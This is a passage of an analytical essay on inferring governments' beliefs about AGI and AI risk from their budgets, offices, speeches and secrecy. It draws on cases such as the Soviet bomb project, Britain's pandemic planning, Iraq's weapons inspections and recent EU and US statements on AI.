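These models are hard to test. Allison admits that documents rarely record the bargaining and that participants' memories fade, so the account of how Kennedy's advisers reached agreement is tentative. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein reviewed the 1999 edition of Allison's book on the crisis and argued that it neither explains the crisis nor resolves some of the original edition's conceptual problems. The models are still useful as a list of rival explanations to rule out before inferring a government's beliefs from its actions.

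The problem is worse in legislatures. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle wrote that "Congress is a 'they,' not an 'it.'" *The Best of All Possible Congresses*, in the New Rambler Review, explains his argument that legislators have many different intentions and there is no clear way to combine them. A law on frontier models might pass with votes from members who fear extinction, members who dislike technology companies and members who want a bridge that the same bill funds.

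### Budgets, voters, lobbyists and laws

Finance ministries and legislatures usually start with last year's budget and argue about small changes rather than reconsider the whole. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made this practice central to the study of American budgeting in the 1960s. Agencies defend their share of spending as well as their total. Allison notes that the US Air Force protested against Kennedy's first budget, which gave it about 4% more money but a smaller percentage of defence spending. Agencies also keep programmes going after the costs exceed the benefits, because they have too much invested in them.

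Budgets change slowly, so they lag behind what officials believe. Spending understates officials' worry after it rises and overstates it after it falls. Suppose an AI safety office has $10 million a year and its director becomes convinced that it needs $100 million. If the legislature never lets the budget grow by more than 20% a year, the office will need at least 13 years to get there. An observer therefore learns more from a sudden break with the trend than from the size of the budget.

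Legislators also have to think about the next election. Mayhew argues in *Congress* that members of the US Congress must constantly work to get re-elected, and identifies three basic ways they do this: advertising themselves, claiming credit and taking positions. A legislator benefits from taking a position even if no policy follows. These positions exaggerate legislators' belief in the danger of AI where voters fear it, and hide that belief where voters depend on AI companies for work. For example, a senator might introduce a bill to ban AI that far exceeds human abilities, knowing that no committee will consider it.

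Claiming credit can also mislead, since a legislator may present a new data centre as preparation for AGI when its main attraction was local jobs. But such claims may still have substance. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025) found that American legislators who claim credit more often are more effective. It also found that voters respond well to these claims, though few notice them.

Lobbying can make a government appear to believe more or less in advanced AI and its dangers than its officials do, depending on who pays for the lobbying. If a chip maker persuades a trade ministry to drop an export rule that the ministry's experts consider vital, the ministry will appear to believe less in the danger than its experts do. If a data-centre company wins a subsidy by promising ministers AGI by 2030, the government may appear more confident in AGI than anyone in its treasury is.

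Legal limits, like those on a US president's power to require licences for AI models, usually make a government look less worried than it is. They can also make it look worried about something else. For example, a health regulator's staff might fear AI-designed viruses but have powers only over medical devices. If the regulator wrote strict rules for diagnostic software, an outsider would think it feared misdiagnosis. When the law demands action, a government can look more worried than it is. If a statute orders every agency to publish a plan for catastrophic AI risk, even agencies whose staff doubt the risk will publish one.

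### Offices for show and promises that offset actions

Some organisations set up an office because outsiders expect them to have one. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations win support and resources by adopting structures their society considers proper, whether or not those structures help with the work. For instance, when safety and pollution became public issues, organisations added programmes for them.

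The official rules often get in the way of the real work, so organisations separate the two, which is the decoupling described earlier. Meyer and Rowan list some of its symptoms. Managers leave the work to professionals and don't watch it closely. Goals become vague, inspections become ceremonial, and nobody collects data on results. In their example, hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information about cure rates.

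Decoupling mostly makes a government appear to believe more than it does, because outsiders can see that an office exists but not what happens inside it. A transport ministry might appoint a chief officer for catastrophic AI risk, provide no staff and ask for an annual report that nobody reads. An observer could test whether such an office matters by asking whether it has ever stopped or changed a project. Even an office that has no effect isn't proof of cynicism, since Meyer and Rowan think the people who keep up these ceremonies often act in good faith. Decoupling can also hide a belief, as when engineers quietly keep a manual backup for every AI system although no policy requires one.

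The same pressure makes organisations resemble one another. Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* reviews research on how organisations grow alike as more of them conform to the same expectations. If ten governments open AI safety offices in one year, nine may be copying the tenth, so an observer shouldn't treat the offices as ten independent judgements about AI.

*Organizing for Inconsistencies* (Brunsson, 1986) describes another way a government's words can differ from its actions. A city government that can't meet every demand satisfies some groups with talk, others with decisions and others with what it builds. Brunsson calls this hypocrisy, but no individual has to be inconsistent, because different departments and parties may be responsible for the talk, the decisions and the building.

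Brunsson's main example is a Swedish city that could afford only one large project. Before an election, its leading politicians ranked 44 possible investments, put a new school at the top and promised to build it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians ranked the school second from last. The next budget left it out and included four other projects, among them a new town hall. The politicians had supported many projects within a year, but the town hall was the only one the city built.

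Talk can make the opposite action easier. Brunsson observes that a liberal government, which took office after 44 years of socialist rule, brought more of Swedish industry into public ownership than any other government. A government that the public already associates with markets may find it easier to nationalise a company. Brunsson's *The Organization of Hypocrisy* develops the idea that organisations compensate for their actions with contradictory decisions, and vice versa.

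Organised hypocrisy can mislead observers in opposite directions, depending on which record they read. Suppose a prime minister promises at a summit to put strict limits on frontier models, while the cabinet gives the country's only AI company free electricity. An observer may overestimate the government's fear of AI from the speech, or underestimate it from the subsidy. The subsidy isn't necessarily better evidence of what the government believes. The Swedish town hall wasn't evidence that voters or politicians in general valued it above a school, and Brunsson suggests that administrators who act independently of political debate can follow their own preferences.

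### How much weaker the evidence becomes

When something unrelated to belief influences a government's choices, it also brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. In the earlier example, 30% of believers and 5% of doubters would write a secret plan for the week after AGI arrives, so the likelihood ratio is 6.

Now suppose that belief decides the matter in only half of governments. In the other half, a planning office works through a standard list of emergencies, and 20% of these offices write an AGI plan whatever anyone expects. The chance of finding a plan is then

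0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25

in a government that expects AGI, and

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.125

in one that doesn't. The ratio drops from 6 to 2, so the discovery of a plan raises an observer's probability from 0.3 to about 0.46 instead of 0.72. The observer can recover some of the lost evidence by finding out how the plan came about. If it sits in a folder beside plans for floods and solar storms, it probably came from routine. If officials took people off other work to write it, it probably didn't.

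### When an institution can have a belief

Governments, and not only individuals, may have beliefs, so "the government expects AGI" may not always be a figure of speech. Legal scholars have defended a similar view of legislatures' intentions. In reply to Shepsle, Ekins, whose book is discussed in New Rambler Review, argues that adding up individual intentions is the wrong approach because a legislature can be a group with intentions of its own. *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* also rejects scepticism about Congress's intent, arguing that groups like Congress make decisions and that readers can find the meaning of those decisions in their legislative context without imagining a collective mind.

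These replies are stronger for intentions than for beliefs about technology. A legislature can clearly intend to license frontier models while its members disagree about whether AGI is five years away or impossible. So Shepsle's warning still applies to anyone who infers a forecast about AI from a legislature's vote.

List and Pettit give a better reason to take institutional beliefs seriously. A group that pursues goals over time has to take its own past judgements into account. In their example, a political party announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will increase defence spending. When it considers in September whether to cut other spending, it must either accept the cuts or revise a promise to stay coherent. Similarly, a government that has officially concluded that AGI is likely by 2032 will come under pressure to plan pensions or military training accordingly.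 If it does so even when most of the officials involved privately doubt the conclusion, the conclusion belongs to the institution in a useful sense.

Functional accounts of belief, which define a belief by the role it plays, lead to a similar view. On these accounts, you believe a bridge is safe if you are willing to cross it, plan your journey around it, and would change your route if you heard it had cracked. By the same standard, a state believes what its planning relies on, if it would also change its plans in response to new evidence. A state could therefore expect AGI by 2032 even if its president dismissed the idea.

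Without the condition about new evidence, the account would count too many assumptions as beliefs. For example, a finance ministry's spreadsheet may assume steady growth for the next fifty years, and the whole government may rely on that figure. But if nobody has asked how AI might affect it, the figure is a default assumption rather than a belief that AI won't transform the economy.

To attribute a belief about AGI to a government, an observer should look for several bodies that act consistently, make sacrifices to do so, and continue over time and through changes of staff. Consistency between bodies makes it less likely that one minister or agency merely got its way, as long as the bodies didn't copy each other or obey the same order. Sacrifices that sceptics would refuse to make help to rule out offices created for show. Continued action is good evidence only if someone had a real chance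 to stop it, since programmes can survive for years through habit. Changes of staff help to separate the institution's view from the beliefs of whoever started the policy, particularly if the successors had no stake in it and chose to continue.

Suppose an army, a pensions office and an energy ministry each start planning for AGI by 2032, without instructions from above. All three give up other projects to pay for the work. Two years later, a new government reviews the plans and keeps them, but moves the date to 2035 after AI progress slows. It would be reasonable to say that this state expects AGI in the 2030s, even if a poll found that most of its officials did not.

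## Past cases in which the belief later became known

Outsiders can rarely check their guesses about what a government believes, because the documents that would confirm or refute them stay secret. Occasionally an archive opens, a public inquiry demands the documents, or an army captures the officials. These cases show how accurately outsiders judged what governments believed and what misled them.

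### The missing physics papers

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. After Germany invaded in 1941, most Soviet physicists left nuclear research for war work. Flyorov wanted the research to resume but couldn't persuade colleagues or officials. He then noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. According to a 1995 New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, Flyorov concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

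Flyorov was right. Britain had decided in the late summer of 1941 to build a bomb, and in October President Roosevelt had told American scientists to explore one.

The silence was informative because physicists in several countries had been racing to understand fission since its discovery in 1938, and a loss of interest couldn't explain why they suddenly stopped publishing. But war could also interrupt publication, as Flyorov had seen in the Soviet Union. Two Soviet physicists calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium, but the German invasion prevented their paper from being published. An American who noticed a gap in the Soviet journals in early 1942 and reasoned as Flyorov did would have inferred a secret Soviet bomb project when there was none. To tell secrecy from wartime disruption, an observer would have had to find out where the physicists had gone.

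Moscow already had much better evidence than the gap in some journals that had led Flyorov to the right answer. According to Holloway in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), a Soviet agent had obtained the MAUD report, in which a British scientific committee concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. The report reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it for almost a year. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, thought the material from his British spies was suspiciously good. Stalin ordered a study of whether a uranium bomb was possible only in September 1942, after news of German work had also arrived. It is unclear whether Flyorov's letter made any difference. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit the secret reports with overturning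 the assumption that such a weapon was a distant prospect.

Stalin's own conduct would have been harder to interpret. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet project, saw the MAUD report in late 1942 and judged the bomb much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. Yet Holloway estimates that in early 1945 the project still had only about 1,000 people, or perhaps fewer. A foreign spy who discovered the project then could easily have concluded that Moscow didn't take the bomb seriously. After Hiroshima, Stalin launched a crash programme, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved.

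In the same years Stalin claimed that the bomb could not decide the outcome of a war. Holloway's history, as the review summarises it, suggests that he did not expect a war soon and was demobilising the army. He feared that the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement. A leader with that fear could doubt the bomb's value in battle and still want one urgently, so the crash programme does not show that Stalin's claim was a lie. This is another case of the identification problem.

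### Britain's plan for influenza

From 2005 until just before the Covid-19 pandemic, British risk assessments described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency facing the country. A briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year and the deaths in a "reasonable worst case" at 750,000. In 2019, observers in Britain and abroad widely believed that the country was among the best prepared in the world. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) concludes that Britain was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, including the Covid-19 pandemic.

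Those observers had confused acknowledging a risk with preparing for it. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and officials virtually abandoned it when Covid arrived. Britain had no test, trace and isolate system that it could expand in a pandemic. Between 2008 and 2019 the risk assessments repeatedly said that the health department had a national plan for SARS, a disease caused by an earlier coronavirus. The inquiry had legal powers to demand documents and asked for the plan, but the government never produced one, and Hallett is not satisfied that it ever existed.

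Ministers probably believed their own warnings, though someone who had seen how thin the preparations were might have made the opposite mistake and decided they didn't. The 3% figure came from a private briefing to a new minister, where officials had little reason to say anything they didn't believe.

A better explanation is that planners doubted they could do much. They treated the illness and deaths as inevitable and planned to cope with them, without considering how to suppress the disease. In the earlier funding formula, this puts r, the share of the risk a programme would remove, close to zero, so even a frightened government would spend little on prevention.

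Short terms in office also discouraged preparation. A 3% annual chance comes to about 14% over five years, so a minister who neglected the problem would probably leave office before anyone found out. In Northern Ireland, the health department warned in its 2018/19 risk register that inadequate planning might leave the health service unable to respond to an emergency. The warning was correct but made little difference, and the inquiry heard that the department lacked the resources to do enough about the problem.

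The failure to prepare for a coronavirus, however, did match what officials believed. The assessments contained only two scenarios for human infectious disease. In 2019 the influenza scenario involved 820,000 deaths, while the one for every other emerging disease involved 200. Officials had based the second on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, although their expert committee had cautioned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond such an event. The British government therefore believed that influenza could cause a pandemic, but that almost no other disease could.

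Hallett wrote knowing which disease had struck, and the plans would have looked less foolish if it had been influenza. But the lack of a SARS plan was a fault that anyone with access could have found in 2019 by asking for the plan.

### Saddam Hussein and the inspectors

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to make sure it gave up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. Duelfer (2010), who later helped lead the inspections, recalls that within weeks Iraq denied inspectors access to places known to contain weapons materials. Iraq went on obstructing them for years, and by 2003 many officials in Washington and London took this as proof that Saddam Hussein still had something to hide. That belief helped justify an invasion, but the occupying forces found no militarily significant stocks.

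The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to investigate, questioned Saddam and his captured lieutenants. Its report, *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), states that Iraq's WMD capability had been "essentially destroyed in 1991". Saddam's main aim after that was to get sanctions lifted, which required some cooperation with the inspectors. But he also wanted to preserve the scientists' knowledge for later, keep foreigners from intruding and avoid losing face. He therefore cooperated grudgingly and only in part, and this looked just like concealment.

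Iraq's earlier lies made this worse. It had hidden missiles and parts until late 1991 and admitted this only in 1995, after Husayn Kamil, a senior member of the regime, fled the country. It then said it had destroyed them. The UN couldn't verify this and responded with more intrusive inspections, which gave Saddam more to resist.

The mistake can be expressed as a likelihood ratio. Suppose Iraq would obstruct inspectors 95% of the time if it had hidden weapons and only 20% of the time if it didn't. Obstruction then has a ratio of 4.75 and raises the probability of hidden weapons from 0.5 to about 0.83. But a proud, secretive regime with other things to protect might obstruct inspectors 80% of the time even without weapons. The ratio is then about 1.2, and the probability rises only to 0.54. Obstruction was good evidence in 1991, when Iraq was closing off sites that held weapons materials.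 By 2003 the same behaviour by the same ruler was much weaker evidence, but too few people revised the ratio.

Observers judged Saddam's goals more accurately. He intended to rebuild the weapons once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran. The regime collected about $11 billion outside UN-approved channels and used front companies to buy banned goods, and its engineers drew up designs for missiles with ranges of up to 1,000 kilometres. Analysts who said that he wanted the weapons were right, but his intent wasn't evidence that he already had them.

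The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq's strategic intent was Saddam Hussein's alone, which should have made it easier to infer than a decision shared with a committee or legislature. But *Regime Strategic Intent* also reports that there was no written plan for reviving the weapons of mass destruction. Saddam's lieutenants knew the goal from their long association with him and his infrequent remarks. Someone who had read every government document could have wrongly concluded that he did not intend to revive the weapons.

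A popular explanation of the obstruction is that Saddam was bluffing, though the evidence for a deliberate strategy is weaker than its popularity suggests. War on the Rocks' *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* traces the idea partly to an interrogator named Piro, who concluded that Saddam had deliberately left some doubt about the weapons to deter Iran. An Iraqi general called this "deterrence by doubt", and Duelfer said, according to PBS (2004), that Saddam wanted the world to overestimate Iraq's weapons. But while several senior Iraqis thought after the war that hidden weapons might exist, they insisted they had no direct knowledge, so their uncertainty doesn't show that Saddam planned it. Many of the captured officials also feared prosecution and shaped their answers accordingly. The Washington Institute's *Understanding Saddam* adds that the official reports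 never settled how Saddam expected to avoid defeat without such weapons. Even with Saddam in custody, investigators could establish what Iraq had more firmly than why it had behaved as it did.

### Leaders who trusted meetings and analysts who counted weapons

Whereas the Iraq case shows one set of observers going wrong, Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* compares how different observers read the same adversary at the same time. The study covers British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration's views of the Soviet Union, and the second Reagan administration's as the Cold War ended. It draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews with former officials.

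| Observer | What they relied on | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Vansittart, senior Foreign Office official, 1934 | Hitler's writings, German speeches and broadcasts, Germany's past actions | Germany would soon try to redraw the map of Eastern Europe |
| Neville Chamberlain, prime minister, 1938 | Meetings with Hitler and Hitler's personal promises | German aims were limited |
| British Chiefs of Staff, April 1938 | The pace of German rearmament | Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942 |
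| President Carter, 1980 | The invasion of Afghanistan, which felt like a personal betrayal after a summit with Brezhnev | The Soviet Union was expansionist |
| Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, 1980 | An existing view that Moscow only seized opportunities | The invasion was an aberration |
| President Reagan, 1988 | The withdrawal from Afghanistan, Soviet reforms, four summits with Gorbachev | Soviet aims had changed |
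| US intelligence agencies, 1987–88 | Soviet forces and their modernisation | Gorbachev's initiatives were merely tactical |

Yarhi-Milo found that leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid personal experience, while intelligence services relied on what they were best at measuring, which was usually weapons. The two groups often gave little weight to each other's evidence. Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, had little confidence in the intelligence reports on the Soviet Union. The agencies didn't revise their estimates of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and Shultz had changed their minds.

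The study doesn't judge who was right, since that would require knowing what Hitler and the Soviet leaders intended. Some cases are easy to judge, though. War came in September 1939, more than two years before the date the Chiefs of Staff had given.

Vansittart and Chamberlain both relied heavily on words, and comparing them suggests that some talk is informative. Chamberlain came away from meeting Hitler with the impression of "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Vansittart paid attention to what the Nazis were telling Germans. A private promise to a foreign visitor is easy to break, but a regime that spends years preparing its own people for expansion can't easily treat the preparation as a bluff. This fits Jervis's distinction between signals and indices, although one pair of observers can't establish a rule.

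American analysts inferred Soviet intentions from estimates of future Soviet forces, but those estimates were themselves based partly on assumptions about Soviet intentions. An analyst who assumed hostility would therefore find it confirmed. In the 1980s American intelligence agencies overestimated Soviet strategic forces, and this contributed to their exaggerated view of Soviet hostility.

The study also found that costly signals often failed to persuade. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, dismissed both the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and a missile treaty on terms that Reagan had sought for years. A government's rivals may therefore ignore even a costly signal of what it believes, though this doesn't refute the theory's account of what observers should infer from such signals. Yarhi-Milo's observers all worked for Western democracies and were judging dictatorships, so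 the pattern may differ elsewhere.

### The errors that recur

An observer who treated low spending as disbelief would have misjudged both the Soviet government in 1944 and the British government in 2019. Someone in authority in each government took the danger or the opportunity seriously, but spending was low because the Soviet Union was short of people and uranium, and British planners thought deaths were unavoidable.

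Flyorov was right to infer a weapons program from secrecy, but analysts who made the same inference about Iraq were wrong. One reason may be that physicists ordinarily want to publish, so their silence was unusual, whereas Saddam's regime had always been secretive. An observer should therefore compare a government's secrecy with its normal behavior, and should still look for an innocent reason for any change.

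The hardest error to avoid is choosing the evidence that confirms an existing view. Vance and Weinberger both did this, though their views were opposed. Nevile Henderson, Britain's ambassador in Berlin, at least named a test in advance. In July 1937 he was disinclined to believe that Germany had aggressive intentions towards Britain unless it broke a naval agreement. Germany could annex Austria without failing that test. Flyorov isn't a clear exception either, because he already wanted a Soviet programme before he noticed that the papers were missing. His inference was correct, but he was so eager that he might have drawn it from weaker evidence too.

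These cases don't show how often such inferences are wrong, because they became famous for their outcomes: Flyorov was right, and the mistake about Iraq contributed to a war. A physicist who wrote to a head of state about missing papers and turned out to be wrong would probably not appear in the histories. To estimate an error rate, researchers would need a list of every scientific field in which papers suddenly stopped appearing and every government that obstructed inspectors, including the cases nobody found interesting enough to write about.

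### Applying the cases to AI

Flyorov's method is considerably weaker for frontier AI models because private companies build them, whereas states built the first atomic bombs. A company may stop publishing its research to keep competitors from copying it, and its government may have had no part in the decision. If researchers in government laboratories also stopped publishing, that would be stronger evidence of what their government believes, because they have no product to protect, though they too might just have moved to other work.

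Low public spending is also weaker evidence of disbelief than it was in the 1940s, when no private investor was going to pay for the Soviet bomb. A government that expects AGI soon can spend almost nothing on data centres because companies will build them. Low public spending on AI safety is stronger evidence of disbelief, because companies have less reason to pay for protection that benefits everyone.

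The struggle over uranium is a closer parallel to today's disputes over chips. In 1945 American forces removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany assigned to the Soviet occupation zone, and the United States bombed a German plant that had made uranium metal. Holloway says Soviet intelligence knew about both and understood that the Americans were trying to keep uranium out of Soviet hands. The United States had little reason other than the bomb to go to such lengths over uranium. Chips have many uses besides advanced AI, so denying them to a rival is weaker evidence of what a government expects from it.

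Private development also puts officials in a position similar to Beria's. Much of what they know about the newest models comes from companies that profit if governments believe in the technology. An official who receives an alarming briefing may reasonably suspect a sales pitch, so a leaked copy of the briefing would not be enough to show that the government believed what it was told.

The pandemic case needs the least adjustment to apply to AI, because it concerns how a state prepares for a disaster, whoever causes it. If a government lists AI among its gravest risks, an observer should find out which AI disaster officials have in mind, since a plan for cyberattacks may be useless against an engineered virus. The observer should then ask to read the plan and check whether anyone has hired the people and bought the equipment it calls for.

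## Speeches, speechwriters and official vocabulary

Speeches are the most plentiful evidence of what governments think about AI, and the easiest to produce. A minister can predict AGI and then drop the subject without losing anything. Such statements can still be informative, and a listener can learn more from them when the speaker's aims are closer to the listener's.

### How much information cheap talk can carry

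The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked this out in 1982, in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Their simplest example has one speaker and one listener, who could be a minister and a legislature. The minister has privately estimated the danger from AI as a number t between 0 and 1. The legislature at first considers every value of t equally likely. It hears the minister and then picks a level of spending, y, on the same scale. The legislature wants y to equal t, while the minister wants y to equal t + b, where b is the minister's bias. Each side loses the square of the distance between y and its own ideal.

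If b is 0, the minister can announce t exactly and the legislature will believe it. If b is 0.1, exact announcements are no longer credible. A minister whose estimate is 0.5 would want spending of 0.6 and so would announce 0.6. The legislature would learn to subtract something, and the minister would exaggerate more to compensate.

Vaguer statements can survive. Suppose the minister says only "low" when t is below some cutoff a, and "high" when it is above. The legislature responds to each word with the average of the values it covers, which is a/2 for "low" and (1 + a)/2 for "high". A minister whose estimate falls exactly on the cutoff must find the two responses equally good, so that minister's ideal, a + b, has to lie halfway between them:

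a + b = a/2 + 1/4, which gives a = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The legislature spends 0.15 when it hears "low" and 0.65 when it hears "high". A minister whose estimate is 0.2 wants spending of 0.3. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the minister has no reason to lie.

More than two messages are possible if the bias is small enough. The most that can carry different information is the largest whole number N for which

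2N(N − 1)b < 1.

| Bias b | Most messages | Where they split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | Nowhere: the legislature learns nothing |

In the b = 0.1 case, "low" is a more informative message than "high". Before the speech, the legislature's average estimate of the danger is 0.5. "High" raises it by 0.15, while "low" cuts it by 0.35. A minister who gains from alarm therefore shifts the estimate more by saying that the danger is low.

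Bias here means the gap between what the speaker and the listener would each do if both knew what the speaker knows, not prejudice or a mistaken belief. A minister seeking money for an AI programme wants the legislature to act as if AI mattered more than it does, so b is positive. A minister seeking calm, perhaps because frightened investors are selling shares, has a negative b, and the example reverses. The cutoff moves to 0.7, and the listener learns little from reassurance and a lot from an admission of danger. A minister seeking votes is biased towards whatever the voters already want done.

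A speaker can also have several biases at once, because several audiences hear the same speech. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) describes a summit in September at which American officials had planned to avoid discussing data centres. According to a source, they worried about the coming midterm elections and about the Chinese representatives in the audience. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, brought the subject up anyway. If he had kept to the plan, an observer might have mistaken the silence for a lack of interest.

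Crawford and Sobel assume that the listener knows the size of the speaker's bias. People who study governments have to guess it, and if they guess too low, they will believe too much of what governments say. The formula also gives only the most a listener can learn, and a legislature that has stopped listening to ministers will learn nothing even from an honest one.

### Whose forecast a speech contains

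The model also assumes that the minister is reporting a private estimate. In practice the estimate may come from somebody else.

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the EU's annual budget conference that when the EU negotiated its current long-term budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She said the Commission now expected this "already next year". She was arguing that the next budget would have to respond fast because nobody could tell where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period.

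A request for the documents behind the sentence showed that it rested on public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. All three run companies that profit when governments expect a lot from AI. A listener could reasonably have assumed instead that the Commission's experts had studied the question and brought their forecast forward by 24 years.

In an open letter in November 2025, scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the claim. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties published the letter. According to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), they complained that the claim relied on marketing rather than scientific evidence. A week later the letter had more than 200 signatures, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025). Shrishak was one of the signatories.

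The Commission didn't retract the sentence, but it weakened the claim. A spokesperson quoted in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* denied that the Commission was predicting human-level AI the following year. The spokesperson said it meant only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested and that planning should allow for different scenarios. A charitable reader can reconcile this with the speech, since AI could approach human reasoning without reaching it. Even so, the Commission had moved from saying it expected this development to something much closer to saying it couldn't rule it out, and it suffered only some embarrassment for the change.

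The sentence could reflect the beliefs of at least three parties. The executives may have believed what they said. The staff who put it in the speech may have believed the executives, or may just have needed a striking example of how quickly forecasts go out of date. Von der Leyen may have held a view about AI before she read the draft, or formed one from it. The speech is fairly good evidence that her office found the forecast respectable enough to repeat and useful for an argument about flexible budgets, but weak evidence that the Commission had reached its own judgement about AGI.

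Shrishak and Birhane quote a passage from the AI Continent plan in which the Commission also expects the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap in capabilities "towards Artificial General Intelligence". More people have to agree on a plan than on a speech, so the idea had probably spread beyond one speechwriter. But if the plan's drafters relied on the same executives, the two texts are closer to one piece of evidence than to two. This also applies to texts from other governments that quote the same few people.

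None of this makes the forecast wrong. Models have improved so much since the speech that, in December 2026, the forecast looks far less fanciful than the letter's signatories thought. But even if it proves correct, it may have been someone else's forecast rather than the speaker's.

### Government text that software helped to write

Speechwriters now use language models in their work. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Ombudsman that the European Commission's reply to a request for documents contained at least one link generated by ChatGPT. In RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, a spokesperson responds that the Commission has its own GPT tool and uses AI in its daily work, always with human oversight.

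Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, tried to measure how common this is. They followed the example of the economist Armen Alchian, who in 1954 worked out from share prices that the new hydrogen bomb used lithium as its fusion fuel. They looked for similar indirect evidence of government AI use by running 3,068 published documents from ten American and Chinese official sources through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates what fraction of a text an AI wrote. Documents from 2021, before chatbots were widespread, provided the baseline.

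In 2021, all ten sources scored close to zero. By 2026, four showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing. Pangram flagged an average of about 7% of the text in the Chinese sources and 5% in the American ones. Of the sources the study singles out, China's internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules for generative AI, had the highest score, at 13%. The highest American scores came from an army journal and DARPA's news pages. Press releases from the White House science office and AI-related documents in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules and notices, showed no sign of AI writing.

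The evidence is too limited to conclude that Chinese officials hand policy writing to AI while American officials don't. The 2026 sample contained only five documents from the White House science office and thirteen from DARPA. Few independent tests have measured how well Pangram works in Chinese, and Pangram's maker helped to fund the study. Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge that the scores may reflect how bureaucracies produce documents more than what senior policymakers do.

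Using a chatbot to draft a briefing is also poor evidence of belief in AGI, since an official who thinks AI is just a writing tool might do the same. The finding matters more for people who study official wording. If a department's paper describes AI as "transformative", a civil servant may have chosen the word after long thought, or a language model may have supplied it and nobody objected. Somebody still had to approve the text, so the wording remains evidence of what the department was willing to say, but it is weaker evidence that anyone there held that view before the text was drafted.

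### Talking up a race and talking down AGI

A speaker's motive to mislead is easiest to see when a claim comes with a request. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

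The official may have been right, but the pitch could also have been sincere. That same year, China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030, which alarmed American technology and defence circles. An executive would have made the same request whether he had honestly misread that plan or invented the threat. The official was judging how OpenAI used the claim, not whether Altman believed it. The episode also shows that a US official heard an early warning about AGI and treated it as a sales pitch.

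Officials and lobbyists have invoked China ever since. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, called it an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules for training data. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would let China take the lead in AI.

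The word "race" is poor evidence of what officials believe about AI because they have used it to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration cited the race with China as a reason to restrict exports of advanced chips, while the Trump administration cited it as a reason to cut regulation and spread American hardware as widely as possible. If officials talk about beating China whether or not they expect AGI soon, such talk has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

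Some of them do mean it, though, and Transformer grants that some people sincerely believe the story and have legitimate concerns. The best evidence comes from conversations in which officials weren't making a public case. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior team had come back to the subject of China, and that the team saw its moves as a way to stop China from getting to AI first. Officials still hope to influence the reporters they brief, but they gain less from keeping up a slogan in dozens of conversations than from using it once in a speech.

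Dismissals of AGI need the same scrutiny. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, another Trump adviser skeptical of AI alarm, defined winning the AI race as a situation in which "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". If winning doesn't mean reaching AGI first, there is less reason to keep chips from China. Both advisers came from venture capital, and The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out* notes that Sacks helped write the rules for AI while remaining financially tied to a firm with large stakes in the industry.

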